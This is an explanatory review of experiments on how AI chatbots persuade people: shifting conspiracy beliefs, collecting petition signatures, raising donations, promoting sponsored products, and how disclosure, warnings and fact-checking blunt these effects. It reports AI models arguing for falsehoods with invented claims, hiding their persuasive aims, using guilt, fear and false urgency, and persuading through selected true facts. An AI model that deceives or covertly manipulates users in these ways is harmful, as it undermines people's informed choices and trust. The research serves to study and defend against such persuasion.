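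The human persuaders' success rate in the last experiment fell from 65 percent when they argued for the truth to 33 percent when they argued for a falsehood. The AI's fell from 78 to 63 percent, although the difference between the two drops wasn't significant. Even when defending a right answer, the humans made false statements, such as that Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall, in 35 percent of conversations, compared with 4.8 percent for the AI.

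### Corrections and what people pass on

A correction can undo the effect of a misleading conversation, at least immediately. After people had talked to the AI that promoted a theory, Costello and colleagues told them that it might have used false information. A second AI, which could read the whole conversation, then rebutted the first AI's false claims. In the first experiment, the correction lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. In the second, it lowered belief by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below that level. The participant who had become 99 percent confident about the chemical spraying finished at 10 percent.

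Outside an experiment, people rarely get a correction within minutes from a source that knows exactly what they heard. The correction also doesn't usually come with an admission that the earlier speaker was misleading them. The researchers measured belief only once after the correction, so some of the false belief could have returned later.

In the fourth experiment, people also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. After an AI argued against the theory, the share of people who would publish a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would publish one opposing it rose by 22.2 points. An AI that argued for the theory had much less influence on what people would post. The share who would publish a supporting post rose by 8.8 points after a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 and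 by 8.5 points with Grok 4, both just short of statistical significance, and did not change significantly with Gemini 3 Pro.

In the full sample, the case against the theories shifted posting 28 times as much as the case for them, but GPT-5.2's refusals inflate this figure. In conversations where the AI argued its assigned side, the ratio was about three to one. The difference was just as large among people whose belief hadn't moved in the AI's direction, so changes in belief don't explain it. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public because sharing something false can damage their reputation. However, the posts were imaginary, and participants only estimated how likely they were to publish them.

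## Whether the same mechanisms move people to act

A campaign usually wants a signature, a donation or a vote as well as a favourable opinion, but people who agree with a cause often do nothing about it. Some researchers therefore think the best way to persuade depends on the goal, so facts might change opinions while something else gets people to act. The elaboration likelihood model instead predicts that opinions formed by careful thought guide behaviour better than opinions formed with little thought, so a conversation full of good evidence should be effective at changing both opinions and behaviour.

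### Signing a real petition

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 UK adults. Software assigned each participant one of eight real petitions, such as the Woodland Trust's call to protect trees or the Electoral Reform Society's demand that seats in parliament match how people vote. Participants in the treatment group then talked for about seven minutes to a leading AI model instructed to get their signature without revealing that aim. The control group discussed a neutral topic such as recycling or antibiotics.

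Afterwards everyone could sign by opening a separate page, entering a name and email address, agreeing to receive updates from the organisation and submitting the form. The researchers counted only people who completed every step.

The AI raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and by 19.7 in the second, where it added about 20 signatures per 100 conversations. Opinions moved much less. In the second experiment, support for the petition rose by 0.15 standard deviations, or less than 4 points on a 0–100 scale if answers had a standard deviation of 25.

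The first experiment also measured other ways of helping the organisation:

| Action | Effect of the AI |
|---|---|
| Signing the petition | +12.8 pp of people |
| Leaving money with the organisation instead of switching it to another charity | +11.3 pp of people |
| Donating from the study bonus | +4.9 pp of the bonus (8p) |
| Clicking the screen up to 100 times to raise money | +2.3 clicks |

The effect on clicking was no longer significant without the child poverty petition. The AI was instructed to get a signature, so the donations and clicks mostly measure its influence on actions it hadn't been told to ask for.

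### Opinions and signatures come apart

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether the same methods work for opinions and actions by comparing the conditions within each experiment. The conditions that shifted opinion most did not also collect the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 conditions in the first experiment (five models with three kinds of instruction each) and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second.

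Correlations based on so few data points are imprecise. The 95 percent intervals run from roughly −0.47 to 0.55 for the first and −0.60 to 0.79 for the second, so a moderate link between the two effects is still possible. Signing rates may also have differed too little between conditions for a link to show up. Each condition in the first experiment had about 430 people, so chance alone could move its signing rate by a couple of percentage points.

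The comparison of instructions is more convincing because it uses much larger groups. One instruction, "Information (Issue)", was to build the case on facts, evidence and expert findings about the problem. The same approach had greatly increased the number of checkable claims in the 2025 experiments. In the first petition experiment, it raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for randomly chosen persuasion instructions, but the two raised signatures by about the same amount (12 and 13 points). In the second experiment, it was again among the best of the eight strategies at changing opinions but the worst at getting signatures.

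Participants' reports of how much they had learned fit this pattern. In both experiments, conditions where people felt they had learned more had larger effects on opinion (correlations of 0.87 and 0.85) but not on signing (−0.15 and −0.16). In the first experiment, the difference between the two correlations is too large for the small number of conditions to explain.

The AI that concentrated on facts about the issue raised signing by 16.2 points, about four fifths of the average effect. Hackenburg and colleagues' conclusion that information changes attitudes but not behaviour is therefore too strong about behaviour. Extra facts of this kind did add nothing over other approaches, possibly because an AI has only about five replies, and using them for evidence leaves less room to ask for the signature.

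### Eight strategies for getting a signature

The second experiment randomly assigned the AI one of eight strategies, most taken from research on how to turn good intentions into action. The table shows effects on the share of people who signed, in percentage points.

| Strategy | What the AI tries to do | Effect on signing |
|---|---|---|
| Combined | Choose freely among all the other strategies | 23.7 |
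| Implementation intentions | Get the person to plan when, where and how they will act | 21.2 |
| Commitment escalation | Get agreement to a shared value, then to an intention, then to a pledge | 20.6 |
| Emotional activation | Arouse empathy and outrage with vivid images of injustice | about 19 on average for these four |
| Identity labelling | Describe the person as someone who acts on their values | |
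| Anticipated regret | Have the person imagine how they would feel if they did nothing | |
| Impact-efficacy information | Give evidence of what one person's action achieves | |
| Issue information | Give facts and expert findings about the problem | 16.2 |

The average of 19 for the middle four strategies comes from removing the other strategies' contribution from the overall effect of 19.7, assuming equal group sizes.

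Psychological tactics do better here than they did against facts in most of the opinion experiments. Poor execution is also less of a worry, because participants rated how strongly they had experienced each mechanism, and the strategies generally scored highest on the one they were meant to produce. For example, people whose AI used the planning strategy reported more planning.

But the strategies differed by only 7.5 points from best to worst, while even the worst beat the control group by 16. The combined strategy beat implementation intentions by 2.5 points, which could easily be chance with about 1,000 people in each group. Most of the effect must come from something the eight strategies shared. In all of them, participants spent several minutes discussing one cause with an AI set up to get their signature, while the control group saw the petition right after a chat about something else.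 Another comparison group that read only a short description of the petition and a plain request to sign would show how much of the effect requires a conversation.

### Converting opponents and mobilizing supporters

Hackenburg and colleagues explain the gap between opinions and signatures by distinguishing persuasion, which changes the minds of people who disagree or aren't sure, from mobilization, which gets people who already agree to act.

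Someone who rates her support for the Woodland Trust petition at 2 out of 7 might move to 4 after hearing facts about British woodland, but still not care enough to sign. Someone else might start at 6 but never have got round to signing. When the AI asks him, he signs, and his rating stays at 6. Facts helped the first person because she had something to learn, while the second needed a reason to act now. An AI could be excellent with one and mediocre with the other, which would explain why the two effects were not clearly related across conditions.

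The data fit this account. The AI changed opinions mainly among people who weren't already supporters, and changed behaviour mainly among people who were. Supporters had less room to rise on the opinion scale, but the researchers checked this and found that it didn't explain the pattern. They did this analysis only after seeing the data, so it needs to be replicated.

Similarly, Planned Parenthood canvassers who appealed to voters' own values had large effects on their interest in taking action but little effect on their policy views. What people were willing to post about conspiracy theories also changed separately from what they believed.

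If a campaign's chatbot persuaded thousands of existing supporters to sign or donate, researchers would mostly miss its influence if they used the usual before-and-after opinion ratings. The experiments also leave the elaboration likelihood model's prediction partly untested, because participants had their chance to sign within minutes. They can't show whether someone converted by the evidence would be more willing to act at the next opportunity.

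### Raising money for charity

In the last experiment of their comparison between AI and expert humans, Hackenburg and colleagues tested an action that could cost participants a little money. Participants talked for about ten minutes with an AI or a professional fundraiser, then decided how much of a £1 study bonus to give to Save the Children. The 18 fundraisers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023.

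Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve, increased donations by 21.3 percentage points of the bonus compared with a neutral conversation (95 percent interval 16.6 to 26.0), or about 21p per person. The fundraisers increased them by 6.6 points (1.5 to 11.6), or about 7p. The AI's lead came from getting more people to give something, by 6.0 percentage points, and from larger gifts among those who gave, by 12.9p.

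About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants a new £1 bonus and the same choice. Neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on this second decision, and the difference between them was 1.4 points (−2.2 to 5.0). This may not matter much for a single donation, because the money has already been given even if the donor later forgets why. It matters more for a monthly gift that the donor can cancel, or for a vote several weeks after the conversation.

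### Relevant facts or more facts

The fundraising result suggests a way to reconcile the evidence view with the petition experiments. The AI that relied on issue information may have used the wrong facts. Someone who already thinks child poverty is terrible has little use for ten more figures about it, but she may doubt that her pound would change anything, and a fact about what a pound buys answers that doubt. On this account, evidence moves people to act when it addresses whatever is stopping them, and the number of claims matters much less.

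The account is plausible, but the fundraising experiment used only one version of the AI, so it doesn't test the account. An AI told to talk about planning or regret might have raised as much. The experiment also didn't limit the AI to human speed and length, so its ability to write more could explain some of its lead.

Participants' ratings of their partners don't clearly favour facts either. They rated the AI furthest above the fundraisers on implementation intentions (15.0 points) and commitment escalation (12.6), ahead of the impact information it was told to provide (10.3). The AI may have used more tactics than it was told to, or the ratings may mostly reflect a general sense of having been convinced. In the petition experiment, impact information was in the middle group of strategies, behind planning and commitment.

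There is better evidence that volume isn't essential. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* compared social media posts for cancer charities written by GPT-4.5 and by people, all limited to 280 characters. The human writers had academic training in behavioural science in one experiment and were paid members of the public in the other. Readers divided a 10-cent bonus between themselves and six charities, and the AI's posts raised slightly more money in both experiments. A post that short has no room for many claims, so the AI must have chosen or worded its appeal better. The instructions invited emotional language and banned false claims, so the result doesn't show whether emotion or facts made the AI's posts more effective.

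Chicago Booth's *Who's asking?* describes research in which AI fundraising appeals led people to give through empathic concern (sympathy for someone who is suffering). The AI's perceived credibility didn't explain the results. The article also draws on the finding that one identifiable person moves donors more than a large group does. Evidence and emotional appeal are hard to separate in practice, because a statement that a pound pays for one named child's breakfast is both a checkable claim about impact and an appeal to sympathy.

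Researchers could test whether the relevance of facts matters more than their number by giving donors either facts about the problem or facts about what their money does, and varying how many they hear. If relevance matters more, three facts about impact should raise more money than twelve about poverty. Comparing both with an emotional appeal that contains no checkable claims would show whether facts are needed at all.

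### Pressure, shopping and investing

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested tactics that pressure people to act, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a hidden goal of arguing for one side of a choice about public policy, investment or health supplements. Some versions were told to use manipulative cues, such as guilt, fear and false urgency. Others had no such instructions and were told not to deceive. A comparison group read one-sided information cards instead.

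Each participant then had the chance to make two commitments, one in principle and one with money. The table shows where the AI did significantly better than the cards:

| Domain | Commitment in principle | Commitment of money |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Signing a petition: yes | Donating part of a bonus: no |
| Investment | Consulting a financial adviser: no | Investing a bonus: yes |
| Health supplements | Consulting a health adviser: no | Paying for a trial: no |

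The AI influenced beliefs more consistently than actions, especially in the first two domains. In the policy conversations, 30.3 percent of replies contained a manipulative cue when the AI was instructed to use such cues, compared with 8.8 percent when it wasn't. But the two versions' effects on behaviour didn't differ significantly for any of the six commitments.

Conversations with more appeals to fear or guilt also tended to be less successful. The appeals may not have caused this, since an AI may resort to guilt when someone is already resisting, but the result doesn't support the idea that pressure gets people to act. The more successful petition strategies asked people to make a plan or a promise. This is a gentler approach, though a series of small promises can also lead someone into a commitment they wouldn't otherwise have made.

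It may be easier for an AI to influence what people do when they have already decided to do something. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports an experiment in which people chose among products. One in five products was randomly designated as sponsored, so the sponsored products were no better than the others on average. When the chatbot actively promoted the sponsored products, 61.2 percent of people chose one, compared with about 27 percent when the chatbot only gave them better placement and about 22 percent with ordinary search results. Labelling the sponsored products and telling people about the promotion in advance reduced the 61.2 percent figure only to 55.5 percent.

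### Cheap actions and paid attention

All of these actions were easy. A signature takes a minute, and the researchers had just given participants the £1. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the effects may not carry over to more demanding behaviour, such as getting vaccinated or changing one's diet. In their first experiment, the AI had much less effect on repetitive clicking than on signing, which may support this concern, but the AI hadn't argued for the clicking.

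The participants were also paid to take part in the conversation. Some may have signed because they thought the study expected it, although this is less likely with a petition that asks for a real name and email address than with a slider. Hackenburg and colleagues compared their results with earlier experiments on petitions and found effects similar to, and often larger than, those of other methods, including face-to-face canvassing. The earlier experiments vary a lot, though, and many canvassers have to approach people who don't want to stop.

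The effects of the eight strategies fell within a narrow range, which suggests that getting people into a conversation may matter more than what the AI does during it. Outside a survey, the people most willing to spend seven minutes with a campaign's chatbot are probably those who already support the campaign. They are unlikely to change their minds, but in the petition experiments they were the most likely to sign because of the AI.

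## Which mechanisms survive a target who knows the subject and can check

The effects measured in these experiments come mostly from people who had little chance to find out whether the AI was right. In most of the policy experiments, software picked the issue for them. In the comparison with expert humans, the chat window blocked copying and pasting, which made claims harder to look up. Jones and colleagues excluded anyone who admitted consulting an outside source.

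Suppose the chatbot that argued with the nurse about the driving charge now talks to a transport planner. She will recognise some false claims at once, and she can look things up. If she knows who runs the chatbot, she will also expect a one-sided case. Researchers have tested each of these defences, but rarely two in the same people and never all three.

### People who know more about the issue

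Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested whether 14 characteristics of the listener changed the AI's lead over human persuaders. After they corrected for the number of tests, only starting opinion and knowledge of the issue did. The AI's lead was 7.0 pp among people who knew less and 5.4 pp among people who knew more. These are presumably people at the 25th and 75th percentiles of knowledge, since the researchers use those percentiles for starting opinion.

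Knowledge therefore cut the lead by a little under a quarter. If knowledge is normally distributed, the lead shrinks by about 1.2 percentage points for each standard deviation of knowledge and would disappear only about five standard deviations above the average. That extrapolation is very shaky, because an online sample contains few transport planners, and experts may resist persuasion in ways that well-read amateurs don't.

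The figures also measure only the AI's lead over human persuaders. That lead could have narrowed because well-informed people resisted the AI or because they responded better to the humans. People who know more about an issue may also hold firmer opinions on it, and those opinions, rather than the knowledge, may have protected them.

Costello and colleagues measured participants' education and attitudes to AI in experiments where an AI argued for or against a conspiracy theory. Attitudes to AI best predicted whose beliefs moved. People moved 5.4 points more for each standard deviation of extra trust in AI, while frequent AI users moved 4.2 points less. More educated people moved only 1.6 points less. Even in the quarter of participants who were hardest to move, the estimated gap between hearing the case for a theory and hearing the case against it was 17.5 points.

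Trust in AI and frequent use of it have opposite associations with persuasion, perhaps because regular users have seen AI make mistakes on subjects they know and learned to be careful on others. But nobody randomly assigned people to use AI more, so other differences between frequent users and everyone else could explain the pattern.

The debunking experiments in *Just the Facts* had similar results. When Costello and colleagues pooled their data with two earlier experiments, each extra point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale was associated with about 2.1 points more persuasion. People whose trust was one standard deviation below average still moved by 10.7 points compared with the control group. Education again seemed to reduce the effect slightly, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.056).

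Believers who had already heard many arguments against their theory were as easy to persuade as the rest. Those who had found the earlier arguments weak shifted less, by 3.5 points per standard deviation. So familiarity with a debate doesn't seem to protect people much, perhaps because someone can hear many objections from friends without hearing a good one.

### Being right, being sure and finding out

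Jones and colleagues also tried their AI that had been wrong four times in a row on people who were unsure of their answer. The table shows how often it won them over in the fifth conversation, next to the results for people who were sure of a correct answer:

| Participant's original answer | Right answers not revealed | Right answers revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure | 89% | 61% |
| Sure, and correct | 48% | 21% |

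Participants in the top row had an average confidence of 21 to 23 percent in their original answer, compared with 95 percent in the bottom row. Learning about the AI's mistakes helped both groups, but people who were unsure still followed it more often than not, presumably because they had no better answer of their own.

The rows come from different experiments, so they aren't strictly comparable. An unsure participant would also switch answers by chance about 40 percent of the time, compared with about 3 percent for a sure one. In the top row, the AI argued for the right answer about half the time.

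Most worryingly, 48 percent of the people who were right and almost certain of it changed their answer after a few minutes with an AI that had already been wrong four times. But being sure of an answer to a reasoning puzzle isn't expertise. In the first two experiments, participants got only 49 percent of the original questions right, about the same as guessing. A planner who has worked on driving charges for ten years has better reasons for her confidence and can explain them.

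People who scored high on "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys thinking hard, were best at resisting an AI that often argued for wrong answers. This fits the finding that open-minded thinkers were easier to talk out of conspiracy theories, where the AI had the evidence on its side.

### Knowing what the AI is trying to do

In their experiment with 1,500 British adults, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr varied only what they told people about the chatbot. Support for the policy rose by 13.1 points when a prominent label said the content was AI-generated and by 12.6 points without the label. The label probably made no meaningful difference because almost everyone already realised they were talking to a chatbot.

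A third group saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and the instruction to hide its goal. Their support rose by 6.3 points, about half as much. They also reported arguing back more and rated the chatbot about 5 points colder on a 100-point scale, but they weren't significantly angrier. The disclosure had a similar effect whether or not people had supported the policy beforehand.

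Even a general warning may make AI less persuasive. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some participants that developers or others can instruct a language model to persuade or manipulate, and that it may present information selectively. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning reduced the change in opinion by 48 percent (95 percent interval 37 to 60). Also telling people which side the AI would take made no significant further difference. The preprint had not been peer reviewed.

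The AI in these experiments usually argued against the participant's starting view, so regression to the mean would move ratings in its favour even without persuasion. The experiments had no neutral conversation to measure this drift. If the drift was large, the warning removed more than half of the actual persuasion.

Announcing the AI's aim mattered much less in *Just the Facts*. Belief in a conspiracy theory fell by 9.1 points among people who knew that the AI would try to change their minds, compared with 10.9 points in the standard conversation. Costello and colleagues estimated at least a 97 percent probability that the announced version kept at least half of the effect. The notice in that experiment didn't describe the AI as selective, which may explain some of the difference. The subject may explain the rest, because both sides of a policy question usually have some good evidence,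 while the evidence on most conspiracy theories supports only one side.

Someone who discounts everything an AI says will reject its true claims along with the false ones, so Orchinik and Rand want future research to look for ways to make people more discerning rather than more sceptical in general. Their warning didn't significantly reduce trust in generative AI, which suggests that people applied it mainly to the conversation in front of them.

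### How people check, and what they catch

None of these experiments was designed to have people search the web while an AI argued with them. Jones and colleagues came closest, but they did the checking themselves and gave participants the right answer immediately. Outside an experiment, people have to decide what to check, and they may do it badly.

*The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports how people using a chatbot to find information decided whether to trust or check its answers. Of 199 participants, 33 said they always checked, 115 said they checked in some circumstances and 51 didn't mention checking. A common reason for checking was that an answer sounded wrong, so a false claim that sounds right is less likely to be checked. The transport planner has an advantage because her intuition about traffic figures comes from years of seeing real ones.

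Checking more doesn't necessarily help either. *Blending Queries and Conversations* (2025), a study of people using web search and chatbots, found no evidence that more extensive checking led to more correct answers, particularly on difficult tasks. People who check a lot may do so because they are already struggling, which could hide a benefit. But the researchers also cite work in which people who searched online to evaluate misinformation often came to believe it more. One participant asked the chatbot for studies to support its claim, and this worked, but one case is weak evidence.

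Even a competent checker may find nothing. If a share *f* of the claims is false and someone checks *n* of them at random, the chance of catching at least one falsehood is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

In the most persuasive conditions of the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues counted about 30 percent of the claims as inaccurate. Under the truth constraint in the conspiracy experiments, 5.9 percent of the claims made for the theories were false. The two studies drew the line in different places, but the figures give a rough range. The calculations below are illustrations, not experimental results:

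| Share of claims that are false | Five perfect checks | Five checks that each miss half of falsehoods |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 83% | 56% |
| 5.9% | 26% | 14% |
| 0% (selective truth) | 0% | 0% |

If 5.9 percent of claims are false, someone would have to check about 29 claims without error for the same 83 percent chance of catching a falsehood. Conversations under the truth constraint averaged only 12 specific, relevant claims. If the false claims were spread randomly, nearly half of these conversations would contain none.

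Checking claims takes much longer than making them. At two minutes each, checking the 37 claims in a typical unconstrained conversation would take 74 minutes, about five times as long as the conversation. When there are many claims, a target is less likely to check any one of them. But a careful target also has more chances to find an error, and one error may discredit the rest.

Another AI could check claims faster. In the conspiracy experiments, an AI did correct false claims, but it had help that a user's own assistant would lack, such as the researchers' admission that the first AI might have misled people. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) added a second AI to persuasive conversations with Japanese participants. When it kept raising objections and stayed unpersuaded, people changed their attitudes less. They may have been weighing its objections or just following its example.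 If they were following its example, a persuader could add a second AI that agrees.

### When every fact is true but someone chose them

Fact-checking can't catch an AI that selects true facts, but a listener can allow for the selection. In 1981, the economists Paul Milgrom and Sanford Grossman separately analysed what happens when someone with private information can prove it or stay silent, but can't lie.

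Suppose sellers' goods vary in quality from 0 to 100, with every level equally likely. If buyers assumed that a silent seller's goods were average, at 50, every seller above 50 would show proof of quality. Buyers would then expect the silent sellers' goods to average 25, so every seller above 25 would show proof too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the worst sellers stay silent and buyers infer the worst from silence.

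The planner can reason in the same way. If the chatbot tells her about four cities where a driving charge cut traffic, she can ask about the other six. If it changes the subject, she can assume the charge failed there. In this model, a persuader gains nothing by leaving things out, because a sceptical listener assumes the worst about whatever is missing.

The result depends on several conditions, and an AI conversation can violate all of them:

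- The listener knows that the speaker has the information. A chatbot may not have data on all ten cities, and she can't tell.
- The listener knows what the speaker wants. Most of the AI persuaders in the experiments had instructions that participants never saw.
- The speaker can't lie, or the listener can verify what it discloses. A model without a truth constraint can invent results for the other six cities.
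- Disclosure costs nothing. In a short chat, a speaker may leave something out simply because there isn't room.

To draw the inference, the listener also has to notice that something is missing, and knowing the subject helps most with this. The nurse hears about four successes and may not know that six other cities tried a charge.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a listener thinks there is a 50 percent chance that driving charges work. A study is favourable 60 percent of the time if they do and 40 percent of the time if they don't, so each favourable study multiplies the odds that they work by 1.5. If the chatbot presents five real, favourable studies and the listener takes them as a fair sample, the odds rise by a factor of about 7.6 and the listener becomes 88 percent sure that the charges work.

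The table compares her with two listeners who know the chatbot picked the studies. The first assumes the chatbot had room for only five, so this listener learns only that at least five favourable studies exist. The second assumes the chatbot would have shown every favourable study it had, and so concludes that any others are unfavourable.

| Studies in existence | Takes the five as a fair sample | Knows they were picked, with room for only five | Infers that all the others are unfavourable |
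|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| 10 | 88% | 69% | 50% |
| 20 | 88% | 51% | 2% |

If 20 studies exist, at least five will almost certainly be favourable whether or not charges work, so hearing about five hardly changes the informed listener's view. The more sceptical listener in the last column concludes that the charge almost certainly doesn't work. She would be badly wrong if the chatbot stopped at five only to keep its reply short.

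The top row may explain why announcing the AI's aim did so little to protect conspiracy beliefs. When nearly all the evidence points one way, listeners have little reason to discount a speaker's facts because they were selected. On a contested policy, a warning reminds listeners that there is also evidence for the other side. The roughly halved effects in the two warning experiments fit this account but don't establish it, since participants may have resisted only because they learned that someone was trying to influence them.

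### What should happen to each mechanism

Accurate evidence that bears directly on the question is probably the part of the chatbot's case with the best chance of persuading a transport planner. The elaboration likelihood model predicts that knowledgeable, motivated people respond more to strong arguments, and the conspiracy experiments show that evidence can move committed believers. But she will already know much of what the chatbot tells her. If she has heard 30 of its 37 claims before, only seven can add anything.

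How well a long list of claims persuades a target who knows the subject depends on why such lists work. If each claim adds a little, the list's effect should shrink roughly in proportion to the share of claims she already knows. If the list works by eventually reaching the one claim that matters to her, length still helps, but she has probably already considered the obvious candidates. If the number of claims is only a cue that the case is strong, its effect should nearly vanish, because she knows that any chatbot can produce a long list for either side. Weak claims might even put her off, as they did the students in the 1984 experiment when the proposal affected them.

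If the AI's lead comes from the number of claims, the drop in that lead from 7.0 to 5.4 percentage points is smaller than we would expect under the pure cue account. This is only weak evidence against that account, because even the better-informed participants may have known too little to judge most of the claims.

A tailored counterargument should still work well on an expert. An expert's objection tends to be specific, so a persuader who can answer it removes a real reason for disagreement, and one who can't will look ignorant. Jones and colleagues found some evidence that argument itself helps. When an AI only stated an answer, participants who disagreed accepted it 25 percent of the time if it was right and 32 percent if it was wrong. They accepted right answers more often than wrong ones only when the AI could argue for them in a conversation. The participants weren't experts, though,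 and someone who knows the literature is more likely to catch a model that answers a specific objection with an invented study.

Rapport, flattery and moral reframing contain little that anyone could look up. Knowing the chatbot's purpose weakens rapport, as the colder ratings in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment suggest. The effect of flattery is harder to predict. Of the strategies that Jones and colleagues coded, it was the most strongly associated with success, but they didn't assign it at random, and a chatbot may praise people because they are already changing their minds. Someone who is proud of her expertise could be unusually susceptible to praise for it, or unusually quick to recognise it as a tactic.

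An argument from the planner's own values doesn't depend on facts she can check, so it could still persuade her, though reframing worked poorly even with ordinary participants. Stories should persuade her less because she knows how typical they are. She learns little from Maria's lung disease if she has seen the figures for bar staff. Her knowledge may protect her less against the feelings a story arouses. In one experiment, Orchinik and Rand randomly assigned the AI to use facts or emotional appeals. They found no sign that their warning's effect varied across the combined comparisons, but those comparisons were too imprecise to rule out a difference.

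The table gives the prediction for someone who knows the subject, knows the AI's purpose and checks its claims:

| Mechanism | Prediction | Support for the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant, accurate evidence | Survives, with less that is new | Moderate: the debunking experiments, but no experts |
| Number of claims, if each informs | Weakens | Limited: the smaller AI lead among better-informed people |
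| Number of claims, if only a cue | Nearly disappears, and may backfire | Indirect: student experiments with written arguments |
| Tailored counterargument | Survives, and may strengthen | Limited: theory and results from non-experts |
| Microtargeting | Stays small | Good evidence that it is small in general, none with informed targets |
| Rapport | Weakens | Limited: lower warmth after disclosure |
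| Flattery | Unclear | Weak: one correlation |
| Moral reframing | Stays small | Weak: no test with informed targets |
| Stories and emotional appeals | Stories weaken, emotion unclear | Weak: mostly theory |
| Fabricated claims | Weaken most, if she finds the falsehood | Moderate: experiments with revealed answers and corrections |
| Selective truth | Survives fact-checks, weakens if she knows what is missing | Moderate: theory and the warning experiments |

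The tactics in the last two rows carry different risks. Inventing evidence makes it easier to argue for a false conclusion, but a check could expose the invention. Citing only selected true facts avoids that risk but relies on the planner not knowing about the other six cities.

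## What has been found with officials, professionals and other experts

Researchers have run experiments on mayors, councillors, civil servants and doctors. The experiments with officials mostly test the effect of factual evidence given in a talk, a table or a short summary. Those with doctors test the effect of advice from a computer that seemed to be helping but was sometimes wrong. None of the experiments had an AI try to persuade a senior decision-maker, so each covers only part of what a persuasive chatbot does.

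### Research findings for people in office

Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, tested whether evidence can change what a government does. They worked with a national association of Brazilian municipalities that was holding a convention for mayors who had just won election. They randomly invited 881 of 1,818 mayors to a 45-minute talk about trials in which reminder letters to taxpayers had increased tax compliance, and about 38 percent of those invited came. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked town officials whether their towns sent such letters. In the control group 32 percent did, and attending the talk raised that figure by 10 percentage points.

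Averaged over all invited mayors, the gain was about 0.38 × 10 = 3.8 points. It lasted much longer than the effects of most AI conversations, but a town that has started sending letters can keep sending them after the mayor has forgotten the evidence. The letters were also cheap and brought in money, so few mayors had a reason to object. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a recommendation without any research behind it might have worked as well. In that case, the talk persuaded mayors because they trusted the speakers.

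Their other experiment tests the effect of evidence more directly. In it, 764 officials, about half of them mayors, predicted how much an early childhood programme would improve children's cognitive skills in their own town. They could then offer tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States in exchange for seeing the result of a real trial, and gave up tickets worth about $36 on average. Most were shown the result regardless of what they offered, and on average they moved their predictions towards it. They moved further for trials with thousands of children than for trials with about 130, which suggests they were weighing the evidence. About a quarter didn't change their prediction at all.

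Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?* describes an experiment in which Daniel Bergan and colleagues showed 232 elected local officials in the US either strong or weak evidence for policies such as rent control and cash assistance. The strong evidence came from several studies with large samples, and the weak evidence from one small study or an anecdote. Strong evidence raised support by about one point on a seven-point scale, or roughly 17 points on a 0–100 scale, while weak evidence barely changed it.

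The weak messages did not work, which suggests that the officials were responding to more than the mere presence of evidence. But the strong messages summarised more studies, so their effect could have come from the quality of the evidence, the quantity, or both. The officials had also chosen to answer an emailed survey invitation, so they may have been unusually interested in research.

### Reading the size of an effect

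Officials who respond to evidence can still misjudge how much it should move them. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, compared people's reactions with those of an ideal reasoner, who would revise an estimate by the rule

new estimate = old estimate + k × (study result − old estimate),

where k is the variance of the old estimate divided by the sum of that variance and the study's. Variance is a measure of uncertainty, the square of the standard deviation. Suppose an official expects a programme to raise school enrolment by 3 points, with a standard deviation of 1, and then reads a study that found 5. If the study's standard deviation is also 1, k is 0.5 and the new estimate should be 4. If the study is small and its standard deviation is 3, k is 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1, and the estimate should rise only to 3.2.

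Vivalt and Coville asked about 400 people at the World Bank, the Inter-American Development Bank and their workshops to estimate a programme's effect, then showed them invented results that were randomly better or worse than they had expected. The results came with wide confidence intervals, narrow ones or none. People revised their estimates more after good news than after bad news, and they paid too little attention to the width of the interval. Together these errors could lead someone to expect an effect almost 10 percent larger than an ideal reasoner would, and to be too confident in that estimate.

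Researchers made these errors too, and the experiment found no significant difference in bias between researchers, policymakers and aid agency staff. Only about 84 of the participants were policymakers, so a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed. But if research training gives little protection, an AI promoting a programme could easily persuade selectively by leading with a small study that found a large effect. Even if it reported the study's wide confidence interval honestly, listeners might not discount the result enough. Vivalt and Coville found that showing people the number of participants instead of the equivalent confidence interval was a partial defence, because they then took more account of precision.

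Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, asked US federal employees for the highest cost at which they would fund various hypothetical programmes. The programmes differed in how many people they reached, how long the benefits lasted and what kind of outcome they improved. According to the Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact*, 192 employees from 22 agencies took part.

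Toma and Bell summarised the answers as an elasticity, the percentage change in a programme's value for each 1 percent change in its impact. An elasticity of 1 means that a programme with ten times the impact is worth ten times as much. The last column below applies each measured elasticity to that case:

| Group | Elasticity | Value of a programme with ten times the impact |
|---|---|---|
| General public | 0.21 | 1.6 times as much |
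| Officials | 0.33 | 2.1 times as much |
| Officials who also saw the yearly cost per person helped | 0.53 | 3.4 times as much |
| Officials who saw two programmes side by side | 0.59 | 3.9 times as much |

Officials may have good reasons for an elasticity below 1, since launching a programme can have political value whatever its size. But seeing the cost per person, which they could have calculated themselves, still made them much more sensitive to impact. So the same true facts can have quite different effects depending on whether someone does the arithmetic for the officials and which programmes are shown side by side, and a chatbot would control both.

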